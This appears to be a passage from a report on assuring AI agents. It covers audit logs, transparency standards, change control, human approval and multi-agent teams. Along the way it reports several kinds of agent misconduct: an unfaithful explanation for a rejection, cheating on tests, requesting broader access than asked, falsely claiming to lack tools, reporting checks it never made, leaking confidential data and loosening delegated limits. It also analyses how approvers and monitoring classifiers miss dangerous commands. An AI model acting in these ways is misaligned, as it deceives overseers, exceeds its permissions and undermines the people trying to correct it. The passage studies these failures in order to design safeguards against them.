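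Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log, including an attacker who controls the agent. Developers can link the entries with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and H is the hash function, each entry's fingerprint is

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Altering entry 40 of 100 changes every fingerprint from the 40th on. An intruder who controls the whole file could recompute them all, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest one. A draft posted with the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, assigns this to a custodian independent of the agent's operator. Another draft, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele's *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (2026), defines a signed format that includes tool calls and reasoning traces. A signature shows who signed a reasoning trace and that nobody has changed it since.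 Whoever holds the key can sign any text, so the signature doesn't prove that the model wrote the trace. Nor does it show whether the reasoning is faithful. Practice lags behind these proposals. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the works they surveyed.

More detailed records increase the risk to privacy. A log that contains complete tasks, retrieved personal data and permissions is a valuable target for thieves, so developers have to decide what to leave out and how long to keep the rest.

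Al-Refai and colleagues distinguish explanations that people can test from stories that rationalise an outcome. If an agent attributes a rejection to the receipt's date, a tester can correct the date on a copy and run the claim again. Because agents vary from run to run, the tester should compare perhaps 20 runs of each version. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that such tests are harder to interpret for language models than for simpler systems, because even a missing comma can change an output. The tester should therefore also make an irrelevant change of similar size, to see how much that alone changes the result.

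### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001-2021

The IEEE standard's levels run from 0 to 5 for each of its five groups: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The 2021 paper illustrates two of the scales for robots:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing the robot's behaviour in different circumstances | A recording of the situation around the robot |
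| 2 | An interactive simulation of that behaviour | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools to help visualise the log as well |

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so "compliant with IEEE 7001" may mean only that the product has a manual. A buyer should ask for the level in each group. In the paper's example, a hospital cleaning robot needs level 3 for investigators, and its designers can skip level 4 because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. An expense agent with persistent memory has many behaviours and does learn, so neither reason applies to it.

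The drafters considered levels 3 and 4 for users beyond the state of the art in robotics. An agent built on a language model can now answer both questions fluently, and its harness can log a reason for every decision. Each level requires the function to be demonstrably present. The experiments on stated reasoning show why this requirement is no longer strict enough, since an agent could have all these functions and still give false answers. The standard's definition of transparency requires honesty, so an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that the agent's answers are faithful before awarding levels 3 and 4.

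### TRACE and signed evidence from hardware

In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, took over TRACE, a specification for records of how an AI agent ran. OPAQUE, which sells secure computing, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation. TRACE relies on remote attestation, which the IETF's *RFC 9334* describes. A trusted component measures other parts of a system and signs the measurements so that someone elsewhere can judge whether to trust those parts.

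The sample record for TRACE describes a payments agent. It lists the model and its version, a measurement of the computing environment, a hash of the policy, the sensitivity of the data, a hash of the tool transcript and the number of tool calls (three). An auditor who later receives the transcript can compute its hash to confirm that nobody has changed it, and can also check that the software was enforcing the stated policy.

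A TRACE record can prove that the transcript of an AI agent's calls is intact, but if the agent acted through a channel outside those calls, the transcript will omit it. A corrupted tool result will still have a valid hash, and the sample record has no field for the agent's reasons. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore goes too far in claiming, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), that wide adoption would let people "prove what they [AI agents] actually did". The format was also still a version 0.1 preview when its developers released it in June. TRACE is promising for showing which controls were in force, because with ordinary logs people have to take the operator's word for that.

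### A plausible explanation that is false

Suppose an employee claims €90 for dinner with a client. A department head has commented on the claim, "I doubt this was a client dinner." The expense agent rejects the claim and explains that company policy requires an itemised bill, which the employee didn't attach. Both points are true, and the employee accepts the explanation and pays for the dinner.

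But the agent has approved dozens of dinners without itemised bills when nobody had commented on them, and it rejected this one because of the remark. The explanation is therefore a false account of the decision, even though every fact in it is true.

Most of the safeguards would miss this. The log shows that the agent read the remark, along with everything else in the thread. The decision follows from the stated rule, so it would pass a consistency check. A TRACE record would confirm that the transcript is intact. The employee has no reason to complain. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, so a human reviewer might well agree with the agent.

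Rerunning the claim with changes could expose the cause. For example, the agent might reject the original claim in 19 of 20 runs, in 17 when an itemised bill is added, and in only 3 when the remark is replaced by a harmless comment of the same length. The remark would then be affecting the decision far more than the bill. People who are satisfied with a decision don't ask for such tests, so the company would have to run them on a regular sample of decisions, including undisputed ones.

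The false explanation also undermines accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* describes three phases of accountability. One party gives an account, the other questions it, and a judgement follows, possibly with sanctions. The employee could question only the missing bill. After the rerun, the company can pay the claim, which the paper calls redress, and compensate the employee for any further loss.

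Sanctions are harder to apply to an agent. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals for which it could face sanctions. That may work for agents designed to weigh penalties, but a language model retains nothing from the previous claim if the harness clears its memory after each one. Responsibility therefore has to rest with people who can change the system. They can provide the paper's remaining remedy, a guarantee of non-repetition, by having the harness remove comments before passing a claim to the model, a rule that an engineer can test as ordinary code.

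## Adaptability and the control of change

Adaptability is the principle of letting an agent change with its circumstances while keeping the changes under control. Even a fix can make earlier test results less reliable. Removing comments from claims before the model reads them would fix a fault in the expense agent, but the agent would have passed all its earlier tests as a slightly different system. Engineers of conventional software keep control by approving one version of a program and reviewing each change people make to it. This is harder with agents because some of their changes happen without anyone deciding to make them.

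### What triggers a change, and what changes

LENS, the framework that rates autonomous systems on eight capabilities, divides adaptability into what triggers a change and what the system alters in response. In *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Systems*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (2022) first used a single scale, from no adaptation to changes that several agents communicate to one another. They separated trigger from response when they applied LENS to medical devices, as they explain in *Evaluation framework for autonomous systems*.

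A system might alter its parameters, components, modes or tasks. The trigger has five levels:

| Level | What triggers the change | Example for the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | It handles every claim the same way, whatever its experience |
| 1 | A person | A manager tells it to apply a new hotel cap |
| 2 | One part of the system | It sends fewer requests after the accounting system refuses some |
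| 3 | Several connected parts | Refused requests and unreadable receipts together lead it to process claims in smaller batches |
| 4 | Collected data or trends | It checks taxi receipts more strictly after staff overturn many of its decisions on them |

Bombarda and colleagues used LENS to assess a ventilator built during the COVID-19 pandemic. They classed its adaptation as human-triggered because it changes mode in response to the patient's breathing. But a patient who stops breathing triggers a change without authorising it, whereas a doctor who turns a dial both triggers and authorises one. Anyone assessing an agent therefore also needs to know who, if anyone, approved a change. Bombarda and colleagues reject the idea that a higher level is always better. This is sensible because a level 4 agent is also the hardest to keep track of.

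Four common cases differ in both trigger and object, and they call for different evidence.

| Case | Usual trigger | What changes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting within a task | Something the agent observes | Its plan | Trials in which conditions change without warning |
| Carrying memory between tasks | The agent's past work | Stored facts and habits | Trials after different histories |
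| Replacing the model | A developer's decision | Most of the agent's judgement | New trials of the whole agent |
| Altering its own tools, prompts or code | The agent's view of its own performance | The software around the model | Independent review and tests of each alteration |

### Adjusting within a task

An agent that changes its plan during a task is still the same version, so this kind of adaptation doesn't affect its approval, but testers do need to check that it works. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes a test for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The test takes tasks that an agent can complete and changes the environment so that an assumption behind the successful run no longer holds. The goal stays the same, and the agent isn't told about the change.

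In tests of seven models on such pairs of tasks, disclosing the change in the instructions restored a substantial part of the performance the models had lost. Whether an agent had observed the change during the run did not fully explain this recovery, so making a change more visible may not be enough to make an agent revise its plan.

A tester could build a similar pair for the expense agent by moving the current policy to a new folder and leaving last year's copy in the old folder. An agent that kept reading last year's copy would go on filing claims without any error message.

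### Memory carried between tasks

Memory can improve an agent's results while making it less careful. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares an agent that keeps nothing between tasks with agents that store experience as text, update the model's weights, or do both. All of them used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, on 109 tasks from four benchmarks, run in five different orders.

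Storing experience as text gave the largest gain of any single method. The agents looked up less information about their environment, but they also often skipped checks that the particular task required. Adding GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded verifiable success, raised average performance further and helped restore the missing checks without bringing back the extra lookups. Training based on self-distillation had mixed effects.

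The result comes from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, it suggests that a learning agent shouldn't be judged by its success rate alone. If the expense agent stops opening the policy after 50 correct claims, it will work faster and just as accurately until the policy changes, and then it will get every affected claim wrong. Testers could detect the problem before then by counting how often the agent consults the policy.

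Testers also have to test the agent after different histories. Ten claims can arrive in about 3.6 million different orders, so testers can only try a sample of them.

Tzitzikas and colleagues propose some controls on what enters memory and how the agent uses it. An agent should accept an update only if its stored facts remain consistent with the organisation's ontology, a formal description of the things it deals with and the rules they follow. Each item should carry its source and date. If the agent's confidence in an item *x* falls below a threshold τ, it should look for evidence instead of relying on memory:

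retrieve if conf(*x*) < τ

They compare this to a computer checking whether a saved copy of a web page is out of date. They also acknowledge that consistent memories can be false, as an outdated hotel cap would be. The confidence rule may not catch this, since the agent has good reason to be confident in a figure it took from the official policy. An expiry date would be safer. If the harness deleted the cap every month, the agent would have to read the policy again. The harness would also have to delete conclusions drawn from the old cap, such as a note that a hotel is too expensive.

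### Agents that alter their own software

An agent can also improve by changing its harness while the model stays fixed. *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model* (2026) contrasts this with conventional training. If θ stands for the model's weights and H for the harness, the two approaches are:

- training the model: θ becomes θ′, and H stays the same
- adapting the harness: H becomes H′, and θ stays the same

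Changes to the harness are much easier to control. An engineer can read a new rule or prompt, compare it with the previous version and reverse it, none of which is practical for millions of small changes to the weights. But engineers can't tell how the model will respond to a new prompt just by reading it, so they still need to test the whole agent.

*Foundational Design Principles and Patterns for Building Robust and Adaptive GenAI-Native Systems* (Vandeputte, 2025) considers software that writes new code for itself while in use. This blurs the line between development and deployment, so Vandeputte wants such code to be reproducible and restricted to its original purpose. For a bank's transfer service, Vandeputte proposes leaving the core logic unchanged and adding agents around it to look for suspicious transactions. If the agents cause trouble, the service returns to its older mode. Vandeputte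 says these design ideas still need experiments, but the bank design is a sensible way to limit the damage.

Vandeputte also imagines a service whose agents write, test and release improvements themselves. The conventional rule of independent checking is useful here because an agent that misunderstands a requirement can write faulty code and a test with the same fault. Some agents also cheat on tests they didn't write. A self-modifying agent should therefore not be able to alter its acceptance tests, its log or the permission checks that limit it. Tzitzikas and colleagues similarly want agents to preserve their constraints and records as they evolve.

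### The MAPE-K loop

Engineers were designing self-adaptive software long before language models. Their standard pattern is MAPE-K, which IBM introduced in 2005, according to *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025). It divides a system in two. As *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) explains, a managed system does the work that users want, and a managing system adapts it. For the expense agent, a managing system could work like this:

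- **Monitor:** record how many of the agent's decisions staff reverse each week.
- **Analyse:** check whether the number is above a limit, such as five in 100.
- **Plan:** choose a response, such as letting the agent draft claims but not submit them.
- **Execute:** withdraw the agent's permission to submit.
- **Knowledge:** hold the limit, the past results and the list of permitted responses for the other four steps to use.

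Engineers can calculate how often such a loop will restrict the agent. If staff review 100 decisions each week and normally reverse 2% of them, the loop will restrict the agent unnecessarily in about 1.5% of weeks. If the reversal rate jumps to 10%, the loop has a 94% chance of restricting it in the first week. These figures assume that errors occur independently and that staff notice them.

This arrangement suits conventional assurance because engineers write the responses in advance. A managed system with three components, each with four settings, has 64 configurations, and a team can test them all. A language model in the planning step could invent a response that nobody has tested. Engineers can keep most of the benefit by letting the model recommend a response while ordinary code accepts only those written in advance.

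*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) describes an early model that distinguished adaptation, which handles changes as they arise, from evolution, which applies changes consistently over time. Fairy, the agent described in *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering*, has a similar division, with a fast loop that corrects mistakes during a task and a slow loop that turns the experience into long-term memory afterwards. According to *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), repeated learning is attractive because each round of monitoring adds knowledge that improves the next plan. The same feedback could reinforce an error, for instance if the loop learns from wrong decisions that staff approved without reading.

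Keeping a system within acceptable limits while it adapts is an open problem, according to Farrell and colleagues, because adaptation can make its behaviour harder to predict. A MAPE-K loop lets engineers see and restrict the changes, but it doesn't establish that the changed system is safe.

### Approving a fixed version

In conventional assurance, approval applies to a particular version of the software. Before changing it, developers do an impact analysis, which uses tracing records to find the requirements, code and tests the change could affect, and they then repeat the relevant tests. For example, if they change how often the thrust reverser software reads the wheel sensors, they may need to retest the opening logic but not an unrelated maintenance display.

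This method fails for a new model because no record connects the model's weights to particular requirements. Developers analysing the impact of the change can only conclude that any of the agent's judgements may have changed. If they retest everything after every change, they will never finish testing an agent that learns from each claim.

The simplest compromise is to freeze the model's weights before approval, which is generally expected under aviation standards for machine learning. For an agent, developers also have to keep the prompts, tool descriptions and settings unchanged, and clear the memory between tasks. A company that rents its model needs a guarantee that the supplier will keep offering the same version.

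Freezing an agent makes its test results easier to interpret, but it also leaves known faults in place until the next approval. The outside world also keeps changing, so Mirto and colleagues call for developers to update their evidence throughout an agent's life.

### Changes approved in advance

Regulators can instead approve a plan for future changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, under a law that Congress passed in December 2022. Its current advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which updates final guidance from December 2024. If the FDA authorises a manufacturer's plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again each time.

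A plan has three parts. An organisation could write something similar for its own agent:

| Part | What the FDA recommends | Equivalent for the expense agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited list of specific changes, with their expected frequency | Move to a newer version of the same model, at most twice a year |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates, with pass marks set in advance | Replay 3,000 saved claims on both versions, release only if reviewers find no new errors, and tell staff |
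| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control those risks | Better reading of handwriting, against the risk that the new model asks for approval less often |

In the 2024 text of its guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to state whether software or people will make each change, and whether every device will change the same way. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the intended patients and accepting images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. Test data must be separate from training data and should generally come from several sites.

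The plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device will generally be "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the authorities can seize it. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and so will most changes to the plan itself.

Another safeguard applies to devices that reach the market by showing they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. The manufacturer must compare the new device with the older device as the FDA cleared it, before any changes made under the older device's plan. This prevents a series of small updates from shifting the standard of comparison unnoticed. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

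The approach suits planned retraining best. It also suits a move to a new model if the developer knows what has changed. A company that rents a model often doesn't know, so it may be unable to describe the change specifically and have to rely almost entirely on tests. The FDA will consider automatic and continuous changes and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. A memory that stores only the names of known hotels might fit within such boundaries. An agent that writes its own tools would fit poorly, because nobody can describe or assess a tool before the agent writes it.

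Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so these changes may receive no outside review before they take effect.

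### Moving an agent to a new model

Suppose the expense agent has completed 300 trials without a failure using one version of its model, which supports an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. The company now wants to switch to the next version without changing the harness.

In at least one kind of work, the model affects an agent's results more than the framework it runs in. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) analyses 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Agents that shared a model but used different frameworks had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, while agents that shared a framework but used different models had the same outcome on only 47% to 88%. Even at 88%, two agents would differ on 60 of the 500 tasks. If their overall scores were equal, a company that switched from one to the other would see 30 new successes and 30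 new failures, with no change in the overall score. Successive versions of one model may be more alike than the models in that study, but the company can't assume so.

| Evidence gathered with the old model | Its value after the move |
|---|---|
| Tests and proofs of harness rules | Still valid if the harness and the format of tool calls are unchanged |
| Hazard analysis | A good starting point, but analysts should consider what the new model might do differently |
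| Saved claims with correct answers | Still usable as tests if the policy is the same and the new model did not train on them |
| Measurements of confidence and of how honestly the model reports its reasons | Expired |
| The 300 failure-free trials | Evidence about the old agent, with indirect value for the new one |

The trials retain that indirect value because the company can compare the two versions. If the new agent makes a wrong decision, either the old agent made the same wrong decision or the two agents differed. Therefore

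P(new agent wrong) ≤ P(old agent wrong) + P(new agent wrong and different from old)

The old trials bound the first term at about 1%. To bound the second, the company runs both agents on 3,000 further claims in a copy of the accounting system, and a program compares their decisions. Suppose the agents differ on 60 claims, and reviewers find that the new agent was right every time. By the 3/*n* rule, the second term is at most about 0.1%, so the total is at most about 1.1%. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the total holds with at least 90%.

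Reviewers have checked 60 claims instead of the 300 needed to establish a 1% bound from the beginning. This saves work only if the versions are similar. If they differed on 12% of the 3,000 claims, reviewers would have to check 360, and starting again would take less work. The comparison also assumes that the new claims resemble those in the old trials, and it covers only what the program compares, which may be just the final decision.

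If the company later has to return to the old model, it should also restore the old memory, because notes written by the new model could make the old one behave in ways the original trials never covered.

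## Collaboration with people and with other agents

Collaboration is the principle of designing an agent to share work with people and other agents, so that each supplies what the others lack and adjusts to what the others do. An expense agent needs this help however well its developers test it. Only the employee can say whether a dinner was with a client, only a manager can waive the hotel cap, and the agent may have to get a missing invoice from the hotel's own AI agent.

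Collaboration is easy to confuse with three narrower arrangements. In supervision, one party watches another and can stop it. In delegation, one party gives another a task and the authority to carry it out. Interoperability means only that two systems can exchange messages and use them. An expense agent could accept delegated claims, stop when a manager presses a button and exchange invoices with the hotel's software, but still fail to collaborate because it guesses who was at dinner instead of asking. Aleti and colleagues expect more of a coding agent that joins a team of engineers, including support for coordination, feedback and negotiation.

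### Where control passes between person and agent

Control can pass at four points in a task, and each depends on something different.

| Point of control | Who starts it | Example for the expense agent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The harness | It shows the employee a €180 claim and waits for a yes | The person reads and understands the request |
| Intervention during a run | The person | The employee stops the agent after seeing it open the wrong trip's folder | The person is watching and reacts in time |
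| Escalation | The agent | It asks whether a dinner was for business | The agent recognises that it doesn't know |
| Review afterwards | The person | Finance staff check a sample of paid claims | Someone can still reverse the harm |

People oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching and intervening, though Anthropic acknowledges that some may simply have got round to changing a setting they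 disliked.

Cosmic, a software company that summarised the study, reports that on the most complex goals Claude stopped to ask for help in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted in 7.1%. This kind of escalation puts little burden on people, but it fails when an agent is confidently wrong. Agents' confidence was a poor guide to their mistakes in the Princeton tests, so a company shouldn't rely on escalation alone.

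### What a person in the loop can prevent

The usual argument for keeping a person in the loop is that an agent can't do much harm if someone with better judgement can always stop or reverse its actions. Lawmakers accept a version of this when they require human oversight of high-risk systems. For the argument to work, the person has to notice the harmful action, understand what it would do, respond in time and, if it has already happened, undo it. If each step succeeds nine times out of ten when the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed only about 66% of the time:

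0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

Approval before an action removes the need to undo anything, which raises the figure to about 73%. However, the assumption that noticing succeeds nine times out of ten is far too generous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

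The decline is consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who repeatedly have to click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Fatigue doesn't explain why testers caught so few commands at the start. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking, probably explains some of that. The setting may also have contributed, since the code wasn't the testers' own and they had little to lose. The experiment can't separate these causes.

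Records of ordinary use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe. A more revealing figure is that 62% of users have at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send someone login requests until the person accepts one to make them stop.

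Anthropic ran its experiment to compare people with auto mode, in which a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier judged the same dangerous commands that the testers saw:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

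Auto mode's classifier caught 89.0% of the commands and missed 116. The testers caught 6 of those 116, so adding their decisions would have raised the rate to only 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. A person who reviews everything an automated check has passed may therefore add very little.

This is Anthropic's study of its own product, and the company used it to justify making auto mode the default in August 2026. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are less conclusive than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The gap in the experiment is so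 large that more careful reviewers would probably reduce it but not eliminate it.

A person who notices an agent's request also needs to understand what it would do. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full control over the account. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to know what that role allowed. Aleti and colleagues propose that developers inspect evidence for relying on an agent's work instead of reading all its output. The agent would point out its key decisions, assumptions and uncertainties. This would save reviewers time, but an agent that chooses what to reveal can leave out what decided the outcome, such as a manager's remark about an expense claim. It would be safer for the harness to choose some of the evidence, for instance by always showing the receipt beside the amount claimed.

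Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments. It applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs and symptoms, then suggests possible diagnoses and tests. A clinician makes the final judgement and can examine the rules behind each suggestion, which is not possible with an agent built on a language model because it has no such rules.

Whether people approve whole plans or individual actions may also matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is closer to what users care about, so they may find it easier to judge. However, users may reject plans because of taste, and Anthropic did not test whether they catch dangerous ones.

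Time is a simpler constraint on human review. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, an hour's work takes about 67 minutes to check. Reviewers then have to skim, pause the agent, or check only some of the actions.

The actions most worth checking are those nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would need about four approvals instead of 500. The harness could identify these actions by tool and hold every payment, deletion and outside email until a person approves it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But its testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of approval prompts is unlikely to be enough. A company could also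 ask approvers to enter the amount and recipient of a payment themselves, and plant some false claims to measure how many they catch.

The measured rate at which approvers catch harmful actions shows how much human review adds to assurance. If an agent attempts a harmful payment in one of every 1,000 runs and approvers catch 13.6% of those payments, about 0.86 payments per 1,000 runs still go through. If approvers caught 90%, only 0.1 would.

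### Why teams of agents fail

Companies that run short of human attention often give the checking to more agents. Whether this helps depends on how well the agents work together. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. They identified 14 types of failure, which fall into three categories:

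- **System design issues:** faults in how people set up the team. For example, neither of two expense agents has instructions to convert foreign currency.
- **Inter-agent misalignment:** breakdowns between agents. One agent knows that a guest paid for the wine but doesn't mention it to the agent that files the claim.
- **Task verification:** missing or inadequate checks. The last agent confirms that the form is complete but not that the total is right.

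*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses the categories to identify three things to check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the finished work.

The runs used models from 2024 and 2025, so the proportions of failures may differ for newer teams. The runs were labelled by a language model. Cemri and colleagues validated their labelling method, but *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models used as judges can disagree about the precise cause of a failure even when they use the same definitions. The categories are therefore more useful as a checklist of possible failures than as a measure of how often each one occurs. *MAESTRO* also found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so a company needs to check runs that report no errors.

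The way a team of agents makes decisions affects how it goes wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents had to estimate a probability. In a team that worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether earlier ones had found real evidence. In a team whose members criticised each other's estimates, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. A team that sought consensus settled around a midpoint. These are single cases, but they show that adding reviewers can suppress a correct answer as well as a wrong one.

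### How errors pass from one agent to the next

Most of this research concerns agents that work for one organisation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that act for different people or companies. The researchers, from Salesforce and four universities, recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own files, tools and private instructions, and could communicate with the others only by message. The agents used recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

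No agent in any run checked another agent's factual claim against its source. In one run, a lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four, relying instead on another agent's quotations. Some errors started when an agent misjudged its own abilities. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. A false report like this could spread until the whole team agreed the task was impossible.

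Agents often didn't ask for missing information. Whether they contacted another agent depended mostly on whether the task specified who held the missing documents. One legal agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" even though an agent in its directory had it. When agents spotted a contradiction, they didn't always act on it. In one case, a seller had said that stock wouldn't arrive for 18 days. The shopping agent saw that stock on a warehouse list but still gave up on the purchase.

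Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol itself checks claims. For agents that work in sequence, this is optimistic. If five agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, and nobody catches an error, the final result is correct about 77% of the time:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Suppose five agents work in sequence, each makes an error 5% of the time, and a check at each handoff catches and corrects 80% of errors. Each agent then passes on an error 1% of the time, and the final result is correct about 95% of the time. This estimate assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. A checker built on the same model as the other agents may share their faults and catch fewer of their errors.

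Larger teams have more handoffs to check. A team of two agents has one possible channel, a team of five has 10, and a team of ten has 45. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, compare this to a growing company, where the burden of coordination can eventually outweigh the benefit of specialists. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' negotiation scenarios, teams of four scored lower than teams of two. Xian and colleagues say that dividing work into a fixed sequence of tasks, instead of by expertise, makes it easier to find the agent that went wrong.

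The best results in the cross-company study came from checks that didn't depend on an agent's initiative. In one scenario, a program compared two sets of numbers and rejected the work when they differed. In another, a sealed-bid auction awarded the item strictly to the highest authorised bid, so deceptive bidders gained nothing.

A good final result could also hide misconduct. Two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the seller's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the dispute and scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. Testers therefore need to judge each agent against the interests and instructions of the party it represents. The study relied partly on automated tagging, and the researchers say it shows which failures occur but not how often they occur.

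### Who sent the agent, what it may do, and until when

Some failures in the study were errors about what agents were authorised to do rather than errors of fact. Agents dropped or loosened limits such as price ceilings when they passed on a task, and acted on approvals that had lapsed. An organisation that receives a request from an agent needs a way to check that the original limits are intact and the approval is still valid.

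Many companies give an agent an employee's password. The log then shows that the employee acted, and nobody can tell which actions were the agent's. NIST advises giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and credentials that expire quickly. Long-lived keys are risky because anyone who obtains one can usually use it until it expires.

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is planning a project to demonstrate how existing standards can be used to identify and authorize AI agents. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), covers how to identify an agent, decide what it may access, link it to the user who delegated authority, log its actions and track where its data came from. One standard under consideration is OAuth, which already lets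 people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password.

One question in the paper is how to apply least privilege, the rule that a system should have only the access it needs, to an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". This is harder than for a conventional program, whose developers can list the services it calls. A company can partly address this by granting access for one task at a time. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the NCCoE was still inviting comments through its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, so organisations don't yet have the practical guide the project is meant to produce.

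The project's first stage also leaves out agents that arrive from untrusted outside sources. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for senior managers, deals with those directly. It recommends three checks before a service carries out a consequential request:

1. **Who sent this?** The service verifies the digital signature of the company that runs the agent.
2. **What did the person allow?** The permission must cover this exact action, and the person must not have cancelled it or let it expire.
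3. **What does the service itself allow?** It applies its own spending caps and asks the person again before anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes, the service sends the person a receipt, so that they can challenge what the agent did.

The second check gets harder when one agent delegates to another. Suppose an employee lets the expense agent file claims of up to €500 until Friday. The expense agent passes a hotel claim to a second agent with a note that allows €1,000 until the end of the month. If the limits in a chain of permissions are *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, and the expiry times are *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the accounting system should apply

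limit = min(*L*₁, *L*₂, …) and expiry = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …)

The second agent can therefore file up to €500 until Friday, regardless of what is in its note. The accounting system can enforce these limits only if it receives the whole chain in a form that nobody along the way can alter. NIST mentions emerging standards intended to narrow authority each time an agent passes it on.

These checks don't help with an agent that uses its owner's browser, because the agent looks like an ordinary logged-in customer. Loosemore accepts that many agents will arrive this way, and relies on caps, fresh confirmation, receipts and ways to undo an action. But fresh confirmation adds another prompt for people to approve without reading. An agent that controls the browser may also be able to click "yes" itself, so the service would have to send the question somewhere the agent can't reach. Refusing unsigned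 agents could also encourage people to use undeclared ones, unless signing brings some advantage, such as a higher spending cap.

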